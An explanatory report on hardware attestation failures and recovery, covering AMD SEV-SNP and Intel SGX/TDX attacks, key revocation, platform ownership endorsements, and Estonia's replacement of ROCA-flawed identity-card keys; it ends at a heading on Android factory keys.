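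Buhren and Krachenfels worked out how the VCEK is made and obtained the secrets behind it from a third-generation EPYC processor. With those secrets, they could calculate that processor's VCEK for every possible combination of versions. They also extracted endorsement keys from the two earlier generations.

The attack needed physical access to a processor and about $40 of equipment. The researchers disturbed the chip's power supply to make its permanent boot code accept their own program. The attack didn't rely on a firmware bug, so the newest firmware offered no protection.

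Version binding failed because the boot code read the version from a label on the program it was about to run. AMD's signature normally guarantees that the label is correct. Once the researchers had defeated the signature check, they could label their program as version 255, and the boot code gave it the secrets for that version. They could then use the one-way function to derive the secrets for every lower version, without needing the original fuse secret.

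This is a class C failure for every chip an attacker obtains. AMD cannot replace the boot code or the fuse secret in a finished processor, and a verifier cannot tell a forged report from a real one. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV's remote attestation "must be considered broken" on all three generations. AMD acknowledged their findings but did not give them an official statement.

For future chips, the researchers suggested sensors that detect disturbances in the power supply, and extra checks in the boot code. They also proposed deriving keys from a hash of each program instead of its version number. An attacker's program would then receive only its own secret, which it could not use to imitate AMD's firmware. However, every change to the firmware would produce a new key, even one unrelated to security, and newer firmware could no longer calculate the keys of older versions.

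A data centre's guards and cameras give the hospital's own server some protection from physical attacks. But an attacker who only wants to forge attestations can buy an EPYC processor and work on it at home. The hospital could guard against this by accepting only chips on a list from its cloud company, or only reports signed with that company's VLEK, which AMD would not load onto a stranger's processor. Neither measure stops a malicious insider with access to the company's own machines.

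### BadRAM and a check instead of a version

In December 2024, university researchers in Belgium, Germany and Britain disclosed BadRAM, an attack that made a memory module report a false size. Two addresses could then map to the same memory location, and a malicious host could use one to tamper with data that SEV-SNP protected at the other. The researchers used this to forge attestations. An attacker typically needed brief physical access to the module, though some modules could also be changed from software.

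BadRAM did not expose the chip's root secret, so it belongs to class A. AMD responded with firmware that checks for overlapping addresses, and added this "alias check" to its SEV-SNP specification in January 2025. The attestation report can show that the check has run. The hospital would learn less from a version number alone, because the same firmware can run on servers with altered or unaltered memory modules.

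### Microcode that AMD did not write

Google researchers found a more serious class A flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. AMD signs each update so that the processor will reject updates from anyone else. According to Google's account in The Hacker News (2025), the signature check relied on an insecure hash function. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and break the protection of SEV-SNP virtual machines without physical access.

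AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, as high severity in a bulletin of February 3, 2025. New microcode fixes it, and on some platforms new SEV firmware lets a virtual machine verify the fix through attestation. The attestation must show an SNP firmware SVN of 24 on third-generation servers and 23 on fourth-generation ones. AMD probably relied on the firmware SVN because malicious microcode could misreport its own version, whereas the SNP firmware runs on the separate secure processor.

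First- and second-generation servers also received new microcode, but AMD lists no attestation value for them. These servers support only the older forms of SEV, whose endorsement key does not depend on the version. Their owners can fix the flaw but still cannot prove to a customer that they have, more than five years after Buhren and colleagues described the problem.

It is easy to install only part of the fix. Ubuntu distributes the new SEV firmware in a package. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* explains that the package supports attestation, but that only a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer fixes the flaw.

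AMD gave board makers most of the fixed firmware on December 13 and 16, 2024, about seven weeks before disclosure. Van Schaik and colleagues found that board makers took a median of 98 days to pass on AMD microcode, compared with 61 days for Intel microcode. At that pace, a typical board maker would have published the update six or seven weeks after the flaw became public. Google released a test program at disclosure and held back further technical details for another month, so those details would still have come out before many owners could install the fix.

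Owners of fifth-generation servers had to wait longer. AMD did not add their processors to the bulletin until April 7, when it gave that month as the target for new firmware. For the first two months, a relying party that followed the original bulletin would have had no reason to suspect these servers.

The repair also changed how servers receive later fixes. With the new BIOS, third- and fourth-generation servers can load future microcode while running, but with an older BIOS they will reject it. First- and second-generation servers can no longer load microcode while running. A cloud company that skipped this BIOS must therefore also restart its servers for each later microcode fix.

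### The disclosures of 2026

Researchers continued to find flaws in SEV-SNP. Three of those that became public in 2026 show how differently a verifier may have to look for the fix:

| Flaw | Access needed | Fix | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Administrator rights on the host | Microcode or platform firmware | Minimum versions, and whether multithreading is off |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's BIOS, but no physical access | Platform firmware | A minimum SNP firmware version and, on some processors, a flag |
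| Code execution on the secure processor | Physical access | Platform firmware | A flag |

StackWarp lets a malicious host corrupt a virtual machine's stack pointer, which holds the address of a program's temporary data. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that SEV-SNP could not guarantee integrity on servers with simultaneous multithreading enabled, which Intel calls hyper-threading. AMD's attestation report includes this setting, as Intel's does, so the hospital can require multithreading to be off. If the hospital allows multithreading, it has to check for the fixed versions listed in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

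*Fabricked* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, describes a more damaging attack because it undermined attestation itself. A malicious BIOS could misdirect the secure processor's writes while the processor was setting up SEV-SNP. The researchers forged attestation reports and switched on a debugging function for a victim's virtual machine. In 2019, Buhren and colleagues had abused the older SEV's debugging function to read a virtual machine's memory. According to Tom's Hardware, Fabricked gave the host full access to protected memory and worked every time.

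AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* nevertheless gives Fabricked a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10. Its description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products" (fifth-generation EPYC), but its list of fixes also includes third-generation EPYC processors. For the third generation, *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide by the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, gives a minimum SNP firmware SVN of 29 and a "mitigation bit", a flag for this fix. A relying party that went by the score or the description alone could easily leave its policy for older servers unchanged.

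The timing of Fabricked's disclosure helped defenders. The researchers told AMD about the attack in August 2025, board makers had firmware for third-generation servers in December, and the attack became public in April 2026. The gap between firmware and disclosure was longer than the 98 days board makers typically took.

Like Fabricked, a second attack from ETH Zurich exploited the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that a hypervisor could change the routes on this network and make the secure processor write values the attacker had chosen.

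AMD's ordinary bulletins also make more work for a relying party. In February, AMD (2026) listed flaws found in its own audits and those of other companies. Some of the fixes were in platform firmware and some were in SEV-SNP firmware. By May, AMD (2026) was using separate columns for platform firmware, microcode, SEV firmware, mitigation bits and attestation values. The hospital has to turn these into rules for each type of processor it accepts, and if it misses a row, it may trust a vulnerable server.

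The timing of fixes was less favourable for two other flaws, Mior and Skyfall, than for Fabricked. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that AMD had SEV firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated August 12, but that server makers would not receive platform firmware until November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Cloud companies that could load the August fixes directly may not have had to wait, but owners who depend on BIOS updates faced at least three months of known exposure.

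The third flaw in the table is the hardest to judge. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 11, 2026) states that an attacker with physical access might run code on the secure processor. AMD considers this outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but it had already supplied fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025. Verifiers confirm the fix by looking for a flag in the attestation report.

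On third-generation servers, the fix did not raise the bootloader's SVN. If someone had used the flaw to steal the secrets that this SVN protects, those secrets would still produce valid keys after the update, whatever the SVNs of the SNP firmware and microcode, according to Buhren and Krachenfels' account of the VCEK. The thief could then sign a report with the flag already set. AMD does not state whether the attack reached those secrets. If it did, the flag would be reliable only in reports from honest servers, and the hospital would have to reject the affected chips by their IDs, if it knew which ones they were.

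## Memory-bus attacks of 2025: leaked keys that no update repairs

In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all required physical access to the server, but no more than $1,000 of equipment each. TEE.fail extracted certification keys from fully updated Intel servers, and the researchers used those keys to forge attestations that passed as up to date. The weakness lies in circuits that no update can change, so these attacks belong to class B, where the manufacturer has to revoke each leaked key.

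WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). SecurityWeek adds Durham University to the Battering RAM group, which had also worked on BadRAM. Intel and AMD had responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but KU Leuven presents Battering RAM as evidence that the underlying hardware was still exposed. In October, the WireTap researchers, now with the company Synkhronix, extended their work from DDR4 memory to DDR5, which newer servers use, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

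Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's announcement on the attacks, lists the affected Xeon generations:

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | September 30 | September 30 | October 28 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel processors | Third-generation Xeon | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors | None | SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | Fifth-generation EPYC |
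| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | A key for forging SGX quotes | Access to protected memory | A key for forging SGX and TDX quotes, and secrets from an AMD virtual machine |

The low cost matters because some services had told their users that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier research had put the price at about $170,000. The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

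### Forgeries that pass as up to date

Foreshadow and SGAxe had extracted the attestation key, which signs quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK, which certifies attestation keys. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign quotes for programs that ran without protection. SGX and TDX rely on the same Intel enclave to handle the PCK, so one stolen PCK was enough to forge both kinds of quote. In one test, the researchers signed a TDX quote containing nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate".

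Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections follows all the strict advice on Intel's recovery schedule. It uses early collateral, fetches the newest revocation list and accepts only the verdict "UpToDate". An attacker buys a server, installs every update and extracts its PCK. The attacker then sends the hospital a quote with the measurement of the approved program, the right random number and the version numbers of a fully patched machine. The hospital's policy excludes servers that lack a fix, but this server has every fix, so the hospital accepts the quote and sends the decryption key for the patient records.

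An attacker can also take secrets directly from a protected program, without forging an attestation. Both methods worked against Secret Network, the blockchain whose master secret ÆPIC Leak had exposed in 2022. WireTap used a forged attestation to join its test network and receive the network's seed. TEE.fail read a node's private key from its enclave and used that to obtain the master key. The second attack did not need a PCK, so new attestation keys would not have prevented it.

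The AMD results were of this direct kind. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library in a virtual machine on a fifth-generation EPYC server. The ciphertext hiding feature on these processors prevents the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone with physical access to the memory. The researchers do not report stealing a VCEK, the attestation-signing key that AMD's separate secure processor handles.

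### GPU workloads without protection

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can produce attestations too. When a customer runs an AI model on a protected GPU, the model's software also needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor, so the customer has to check both.

Chuang and colleagues tested this arrangement on dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running programs inside TDX. They forged the TDX attestation with their stolen key and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They used these to attack two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

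A customer of such a chat service would have believed that nobody else could read the conversations, although the operator could have read all of them. The researchers did not need to break the GPU or steal a key from it, because they borrowed a valid attestation from a real GPU that was not doing the customer's work. NVIDIA could not have prevented this just by protecting the GPU's keys better, because the customer relied on the Intel processor for evidence that the attested GPU was the one running the workload.

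### Why microcode does not help

Intel's early SGX desktop processors encrypted enclave memory so that the same value looked different each time the processor wrote it. They also kept a tree of counters in memory to detect data that someone had altered or replaced with an old copy.

Intel left this protection out of its large servers because the tree would have required too much reading and storage. Intel's *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that the processor has to fetch several levels of the tree when it uses enclave memory, which slows programs down. In the existing design, each additional level multiplied the memory it could protect by eight. Chuang and colleagues describe the move to servers as an increase from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048. Covering that would have taken four more levels (8⁴ = 4,096), each adding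 more reading and storage.

Server processors therefore use a simpler method, in which the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone who watches the memory cannot decrypt it directly but can tell when a value reappears at the same address. Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to recover keys.

Intel had described this limit publicly in March 2021, when Johnson and colleagues stated that server SGX does not protect against physical attacks that alter memory or replay old data. It keeps data secret from an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, but not from one who watches while the data changes.

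Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode cannot update the circuit that encrypts memory. Microcode with a higher SVN would give every server a new PCK, but an attacker who still had a server could extract its new key too. The researchers call for further work on encryption that suits large memories without producing such repetitions, which might protect future processors but not those already in data centres.

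### A threat outside the threat model

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel wrote that TEE.fail "does not change" its earlier statement to that effect, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

Intel had published the limits of server SGX years earlier, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding them. The researchers object more to how people use these processors. Vendors design server TEEs for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, but many services choose TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admitted any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it was. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating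 who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. If the operator can extract the chip's keys in a quarter of an hour, the customer has to trust the operator again.

The TEE.fail study included BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble Ethereum transaction blocks and handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Flashbots, the organisation behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory. Real operators must use approved cloud environments, where Flashbots considers such attacks infeasible, and BuilderNet also checks each machine's network address against a list. A forged attestation would therefore not be enough to join, and Flashbots saw no need to change anything.

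This is a good defence of BuilderNet as it ran in 2025. But it depends on trusting Flashbots to choose the operators and their data centres, and many users of TEEs hoped to avoid that kind of trust. Flashbots wants to open BuilderNet to more operators later and says this will require stronger guarantees. According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted its operators by some means besides attestation or began to afterwards.

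The review describes armed guards, biometric checks and round-the-clock surveillance at the largest cloud companies. An outsider would have to get equipment past these defences, attach it to a running server and leave with the data, probably with help from several people. Researchers at KU Leuven worry more about people who already have access, such as maintenance staff, or about a government that conducts large-scale surveillance. They say their attack leaves no trace. The hospital can reasonably conclude that physical attacks are much less likely in a well-run data centre, but it has to rely on the cloud company for this protection, because the processor cannot report such attacks.

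A simpler problem is that the hospital cannot tell from an ordinary TDX quote which data centre the server is in. The review gives Google Cloud as an example. A quote from one of its TDX machines shows a genuine Intel processor and the expected firmware, but has no signature from Google. Google publishes the firmware, so someone could run it on a server in a basement and produce a quote that looks the same. Google's guards would not protect the hospital from that server. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature that identifies its cloud, but its customers have to trust more of Microsoft's own software.

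### Revocation needs somebody to notice

On November 9, 2025, 12 days after TEE.fail became public, Intel revoked the certificate used by the researchers' quote-forging bot. It asked verifier operators to download a revocation list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time that day. Verifiers with an older cached list kept accepting the forgeries. Any that enforced the list's 30-day expiry would have stopped by about December 9.

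Intel knew which key to revoke in this case because the researchers had built the bot to demonstrate the problem. A thief would not disclose the theft, and under DCAP Intel no longer sees the quotes, so it cannot check them for signs of misuse. It therefore asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it to its security team.

A relying party could look for some signs of misuse, such as a PCK certificate that appears on many supposed servers or in two countries at once. Each certificate belongs to one platform, so this is as suspicious as a repeated EPID pseudonym. But these checks catch only attackers who use a stolen key carelessly or too widely. An attacker who wants the hospital's records needs to forge only one quote, and it can look normal.

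In late December, Intel (2025) released a version of its Windows attestation software whose verification enclave can handle longer revocation lists. These lists can hold more revoked certificates, but someone still has to identify the leaked keys.

Intel's regular TCB recoveries can retire stolen keys even if nobody has noticed the theft, provided they raise a version number used to derive the PCK. A thief who had only brief access to a server can then no longer forge attestations, although this takes effect only after 12 months where relying parties keep Intel's default settings.

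The latest recovery, TCB-R 21, probably does not help in this way on the Xeon generations where it requires only a new TDX module. The verifier reads the module's version from the quote, and someone with a stolen PCK can write any version there. Forgeries made with a key taken from a server that met the previous recovery should therefore still pass as up to date.

### What a factory reset changes

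In November 2025, a user named Elod asked on Intel's forum what an operator should do about a leaked PCK, in a post titled *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. Elod pointed out that an attacker could extract the key months or years before the operator installed the server, for instance if the processor was second-hand, and use it later. Elod asked whether the operator could give the machine new keys, inspect it and then lock it away. Nobody had replied by the end of the month.

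According to *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*, Intel's documentation for these servers, the PCK of a Xeon Scalable server comes from platform keys that its processors share, not directly from the root secrets in its fuses. The processors generate the platform keys at random when the server first starts with SGX enabled. Each processor encrypts a copy with its own hardware key, and the BIOS stores the encrypted copies.

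An SGX factory reset, which the owner selects in the BIOS, deletes the stored copies of the platform keys, so the processors generate new ones at the next start. The owner then has to register the server with Intel again to get a new PCK certificate.

| | After the reset |
|---|---|
| Platform keys | New and random |
| PCK | New, with a new certificate after registration |
| Platform Instance ID (PIID), which identifies this set of platform keys | New |
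| Data that enclaves had sealed | No longer readable |
| Each processor's hardware key | Unchanged |
| The key with which each processor signs its registration | Unchanged if the microcode version stays the same |
| The old PCK in a thief's hands | Still able to sign |

The reset lets an honest owner recover from a leaked key. If a cloud company fears that a technician has extracted a server's PCK, it can remove the technician's access, reset the server and ask Intel to revoke the old certificate. Any stolen key then stops working, and the server keeps passing attestation with its new key. Without the reset, revocation would also make the honest server fail attestation. The plan Elod suggested should work for similar reasons, as long as nobody has extracted the hardware key. Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting it.

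But the reset alone does not cancel the old key. If the company resets the server without reporting the leak, the hospital could still receive a forged quote under the old certificate and would have no reason to reject it.

A dishonest owner could also use the reset after Intel revokes a PCK, generating new platform keys, registering the server again and extracting the new PCK. Intel can prevent this by revoking the processor's registration certificate, because its registration service refuses processors whose certificates have been revoked. Its November notice mentioned only the revocation list for PCK certificates, so it is unclear whether Intel also blocked the processors behind the bot.

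### Naming the owner of a machine

After TEE.fail, the hospital needs to know who controls the server as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues suggest that services verify a server's location or keep a list of individual processors in places they trust. Secret Network and several other projects announced Proof of Cloud, a joint effort in which people go and check that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. The Ritual engineer notes that somebody has to verify each processor separately, which would be slow for a large cloud.

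Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines its format. The cloud company, or a service acting for it, signs one POE for each server. The POE contains the server's PIID and the owner's name, preferably as an internet domain. When the hospital receives a quote, its verifier compares the PIID in the quote with the one in the POE. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name, and the hospital decides whether it trusts that company.

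This would stop the attacker with a server in the basement. The attacker can forge a quote with the stolen PCK, but its certificate contains the basement server's PIID, and no cloud company has signed a POE for that PIID. The attacker cannot substitute the PIID of a cloud server without that server's PCK. If someone steals a key from a cloud company's server, the forged quotes identify the company, which gives investigators a lead and the company a reason to guard its machines.

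A POE does not show that the owner guards the server. Intel does not sign POEs, so the hospital also has to work out for itself whose signatures to accept.

The format has no way to revoke an individual POE. Bronk and colleagues instead require an expiry date and recommend a short period, perhaps ending with each of Intel's TCB recoveries. But they set no maximum, and the default in Intel's tool is five years. Suppose the cloud company issues a five-year POE in January, a technician extracts the server's PCK in March, and the company resets the server in April. The reset server has a new PIID and needs a new POE, but the thief still has the old PCK, and the unexpired old POE still matches the old PIID.

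The Ritual engineer argues in a review that forged quotes under the old identity will fail against current endorsements. They will if the hospital gets a current list of POEs from the company. But if the hospital accepts any unexpired POE and the thief supplies the old one, the forgery passes. The hospital is then protected only if Intel revokes the PCK or the company revokes the certificate it used to sign the POE. The draft suggests using separate signing certificates for different fleets or batches, so that a company can cancel one group of POEs without affecting the rest.

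As of December 2026, POE is still an unfinished standard, and its July draft expires on January 24, 2027. In the spring, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* the first version of a tool that extracted machine identities, one of the steps in producing a POE. The July draft describes a generator that also creates the statements and a verifier that reads them.

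When the Ritual engineer wrote the review, operators still had to distribute POEs separately from their quotes. Intel had described a later version of DCAP that would include POEs in the quotes, and the engineer expected operators to wait for it instead of building a system they would soon have to replace. Google was reportedly working on its own link between TDX quotes and its cloud, and it was unclear whether it would adopt Intel's format. Nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

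### Root keys from an old Intel chip

The factory reset works on Xeon Scalable servers because their owners can replace the platform keys. Johnson and colleagues explain that on simpler machines with one processor, the PCK comes directly from the root provisioning key in the fuses, and nobody can replace that key. The extraction of root keys from a Gemini Lake Celeron, announced in August 2024, is therefore more serious for that chip than TEE.fail is for a server.

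Intel replied that the extracted key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would endanger only the computer it came from. The researchers had gained access through older flaws, some known since 2017. Of the four chip families with these flaws, only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh support SGX.

Researchers from the same company, Positive Technologies, kept working on the encryption. In March 2025 one of them claimed to have extracted another key, which Intel uses to encrypt security fuses. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) repeats that updated and properly configured systems are safe, and blames the manufacturer of one test machine for skipping a recommended step at the end of production. The claim about the Global Wrapping Key followed a year later. Having that key would remove the encryption as an obstacle on these chips.

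Intel's point about individual computers still holds. The wrapping key's name suggests that many chips share it. If they do, an attacker could extract it once and reuse it, but would still need physical access to each chip to get its root key. The failure would become class C for the whole family only if someone found a way to collect the root keys without physical access to the chips.

In its advisory, updated in April 2026, Intel states that it will not provide additional mitigations for the covered products. Intel described the changes to its attestation data as "informational". They cover only one of the two processor versions Intel lists as affected, and that version was already past its normal support period. The changes presumably leave the verdict the same, so a relying party that still accepts Gemini Lake computers has to read the advisories in the table or exclude these chips itself.

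## Estonian identity cards and Android phones: re-keying a whole population

An authority can replace keys faster if it does not have to wait for board makers and cloud companies. After researchers found a flaw in the chips of its identity cards in 2017, Estonia replaced the keys on 494,000 cards in about five months. Newer Android phones get fresh attestation certificates from Google's servers about every two months, and Google can refuse to issue them.

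Like a server's processor, an identity card contains a private key that an authority has certified, although the card does not attest to the software it runs. If the key becomes unsafe, thousands of services have to stop accepting it and start accepting another.

### The flaw in the cards

Estonian citizens must have an identity card, and they use the private keys on its chip to log in to services and put legally binding signatures on documents. *A Multifaceted Assessment Framework for Electronic Identity Schemes* (Lips, 2023) reports that Estonians made 99% of bank transfers electronically and filed 98% of tax returns online. Lips helped manage the crisis at the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards.

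The cards used RSA key pairs, which are secure only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public key, which anyone may see. Software from Infineon, which makes the chips, had generated pairs for which this calculation was feasible. The Czech and Slovak researchers who discovered the flaw called it ROCA, short for Return of Coppersmith's Attack.

An attacker could forge a card's signature without having the card, using only its public key and a great deal of computing power. Entrust (2017), which sells digital certificates, estimated that attacking a key of a common length would cost about $40,000. At that price, attacking every Estonian card would have cost about $30 billion, but someone who wanted to forge one minister's signature might have been willing to pay $40,000.

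Estonia missed an early warning. Austria revoked a few thousand of its own certificates on June 9, 2017 and informed other EU countries. Estonia's incident team received the message on June 20. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certification, describes a memo, probably this one, that named the company behind the platform's integration but not the chip's maker. The Estonian government did not realise that the memo concerned its cards. Estonia learned of the danger on August 30, when the researchers contacted its Information System Authority (RIA).

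| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early February 2017 | Researchers tell Infineon |
| June 20 | Estonia receives Austria's warning |
| August 30 | Researchers tell RIA |
| Early September | Estonia announces the flaw |
| October 25 | RIA releases the new software |
| October 31 | Renewal opens to all holders of affected cards |
| November 3 | The police board suspends the certificates of 760,000 cards |
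| March 31, 2018 | Last day to renew |
| April 1, 2018 | The police board revokes the remaining certificates |

### Two months on weak keys

When Estonia announced the flaw, it had no fix and left the cards in use. As a precaution, RIA restricted access to the database of public keys, according to the announcement quoted in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017). This hindered only attackers who had not already copied the database. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) analysed certificates from the same public repository, and other people may have kept copies too.

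The police board first argued that it lacked legal grounds to revoke all the certificates. According to the Estonian newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna, the board held that a theoretical risk was not enough and that it would have a duty to revoke them only if someone cracked an actual card. There were also practical reasons to wait. Revocation would have disrupted health services, tax, payments and the government's own document exchange, according to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts involved in the case.

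The board still saw no reason to suspend anything when the researchers published a summary in the autumn, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. It changed its mind after they released the full details, which Estonia had expected on October 30. Other experts quickly looked for cheaper attacks. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported Bernstein and Lange's estimate that fast graphics cards might cut the average cost to $2,000 in energy.

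Estonia in effect gave the weak keys a grace period of 65 days after the researchers' warning. Most cardholders had far less time, because renewal opened only three days before the suspension. About 40,000 cardholders had renewed by the night of November 2, according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017), an AFP news report.

### A second algorithm on the chip

Estonia put new keys on the existing cards instead of replacing all the cards. Each card had to generate its own key, because whoever made a key elsewhere could keep a copy. The flaw was in the cards' RSA key generator, so a longer RSA key would have come from the same faulty software.

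The chip also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which does not use the RSA generator. Estonia updated the card software to let each card generate a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, then certified the new key. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a summary of the authority's own review, concludes that the country would have suffered much more if the card's firmware had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

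In the terms used for processors, this was a class A flaw. It put every RSA key on the affected cards in doubt, but the chip could still generate sound keys for another algorithm. If the fault had been in a component that both algorithms relied on, such as the random number generator, the cards might have needed physical replacement.

Estonia could also deliver the repair remotely, because it had built a system for remote certificate updates before the crisis. Cardholders needed a computer with an internet connection, a card reader and the official software. Those who could not or did not want to update remotely could go to a police office.

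The engineers quickly settled on elliptic curves. Most of the time went into developing and testing the card software, adjusting the remote update system and preparing service providers, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, a case study by Cybernetica, an Estonian security company that worked on the repair. Close to 5,000 public and private services used the card, and a new key worked only at services that could check it. Lips adds that the new cards temporarily lacked the encryption function that many public bodies used to send documents securely.

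### Who could renew first

The renewal system had technical problems as soon as it opened on October 31, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The suspension then gave hundreds of thousands of people a reason to use it at once.

From noon on Friday, November 3 until the following Monday morning, RIA reserved remote renewal for people who needed the card every day at work. RIA's *From Friday noon remote updating will only be available to those who* (2017) names medicine, rescue services, the courts and law enforcement as priorities. ID.ee, the card's official website, put the number of people with priority at about 35,000. Anyone else with an urgent need had to go to a police office. The police extended opening hours and set up temporary counters in shopping centres and hospitals.

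ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reported that about 18,000 cards could not be renewed remotely because they predated the remote system. Their holders also had to visit an office.

By November 6, people had renewed about 92,000 cards remotely and 28,000 at offices, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017). The 28,000 office renewals had taken 13 days. At that pace, the offices alone would have needed about seven and a half months to renew the 494,000 cards that people eventually renewed.

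The letters about the suspension caused confusion. The law required the police board to notify everyone whose certificates it had suspended, including around 50,000 people who had renewed by the time the last letters went out. Parents received letters about their children's cards, which accounted for about 120,000 of the 760,000. Many recipients contacted the board because they had already renewed or their own card did not have the flaw. Children who never used their cards electronically did not need to renew them.

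### The cards that never came back

RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that people had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March, and that the police board revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 others on April 1. The final total of about 800,000 affected cards is higher than the 760,000 suspended because some people had renewed before the suspension. It is also higher than the first estimate of 750,000, which Estonia made while it was still issuing affected cards.

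More than a third of the cards never got new keys. This did little harm, since most of their holders had not used them electronically for a year and the cards remained valid as physical identity documents. Only about 30,000 of the unrenewed cards had been used electronically. RIA calculated that 95% of electronically used cards had been renewed, which is a better measure of success than the share of all cards renewed.

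RIA attributes part of this result to suspending certificates rather than revoking them. A suspended certificate stopped working, but its holder could still renew it, whereas after revocation the holder had to apply for a new card. RIA says other countries revoked their certificates, but Lips reports that Slovakia and Spain also suspended theirs. Spain suspended more than 10 million with little visible effect, because few Spaniards used their cards electronically. Estonia's larger advantage was probably that its citizens could renew their certificates at home.

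During the repair, people could also use Mobile-ID, which puts a digital identity on a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw. It gained 26,000 users in the crisis, bringing its total to 160,000.

Replacing the keys did not cast doubt on old signatures. Cybernetica explains that Estonian digital signatures carry a time stamp, so a holder can prove that a signature dates from before anyone knew of the flaw. Replacing the keys could not protect documents already encrypted for a weak key. Anyone who had intercepted one could still calculate the key and read the document, just as Secret Network's old seed still decrypts old transactions.

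RIA knew of no case where the flaw had been abused. The calculation would leave no trace on the card, but to impersonate someone, the attacker would have to log in to a service or present a signed document, and the victim might notice. The lack of reports is therefore somewhat more reassuring than it was after Foreshadow.

Much of the response was improvised. Valtna-Dvořák found that Estonia did not use its formal emergency plan, partly because nobody had broken a card, and that no single institution was clearly responsible for electronic identity. The improvisation succeeded because the experts knew one another and worked long hours, and because private companies offered help, conditions that a larger country could not count on.

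### Keys that the cards had not made

The repair relied on each card generating its own key. In 2018, Estonia discovered that some earlier keys had not been generated this way. Parsovs found that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip and, in several cases, had put the same key on different people's cards, so those people could have impersonated each other.

Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that the problem affected more than 70,000 cards, of which about 12,500 were still in circulation. Their holders had two weeks left to replace them. According to the newspaper, experts believed that the manufacturer, Gemalto, had generated keys this way to avoid long queues. Gemalto denied wrongdoing.

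Harrik, in an article on Parsovs's doctoral research, reports that security audits missed for five years that keys were being generated outside the chip. Margus Arm of RIA replied that audits check whether a process meets its requirements and cannot catch faults in the requirements themselves. But generating keys outside the chip broke the requirements, so his answer does not explain why the audits missed it. Parsovs wanted a design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is dishonest, though he said this needed more research.

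A certificate shows whose key it is but not where the key was generated, which is a problem for any authority that replaces keys. Estonia could count its renewed cards precisely, but it still had to trust the chip and its maker about what was on them.

### Android's factory keys

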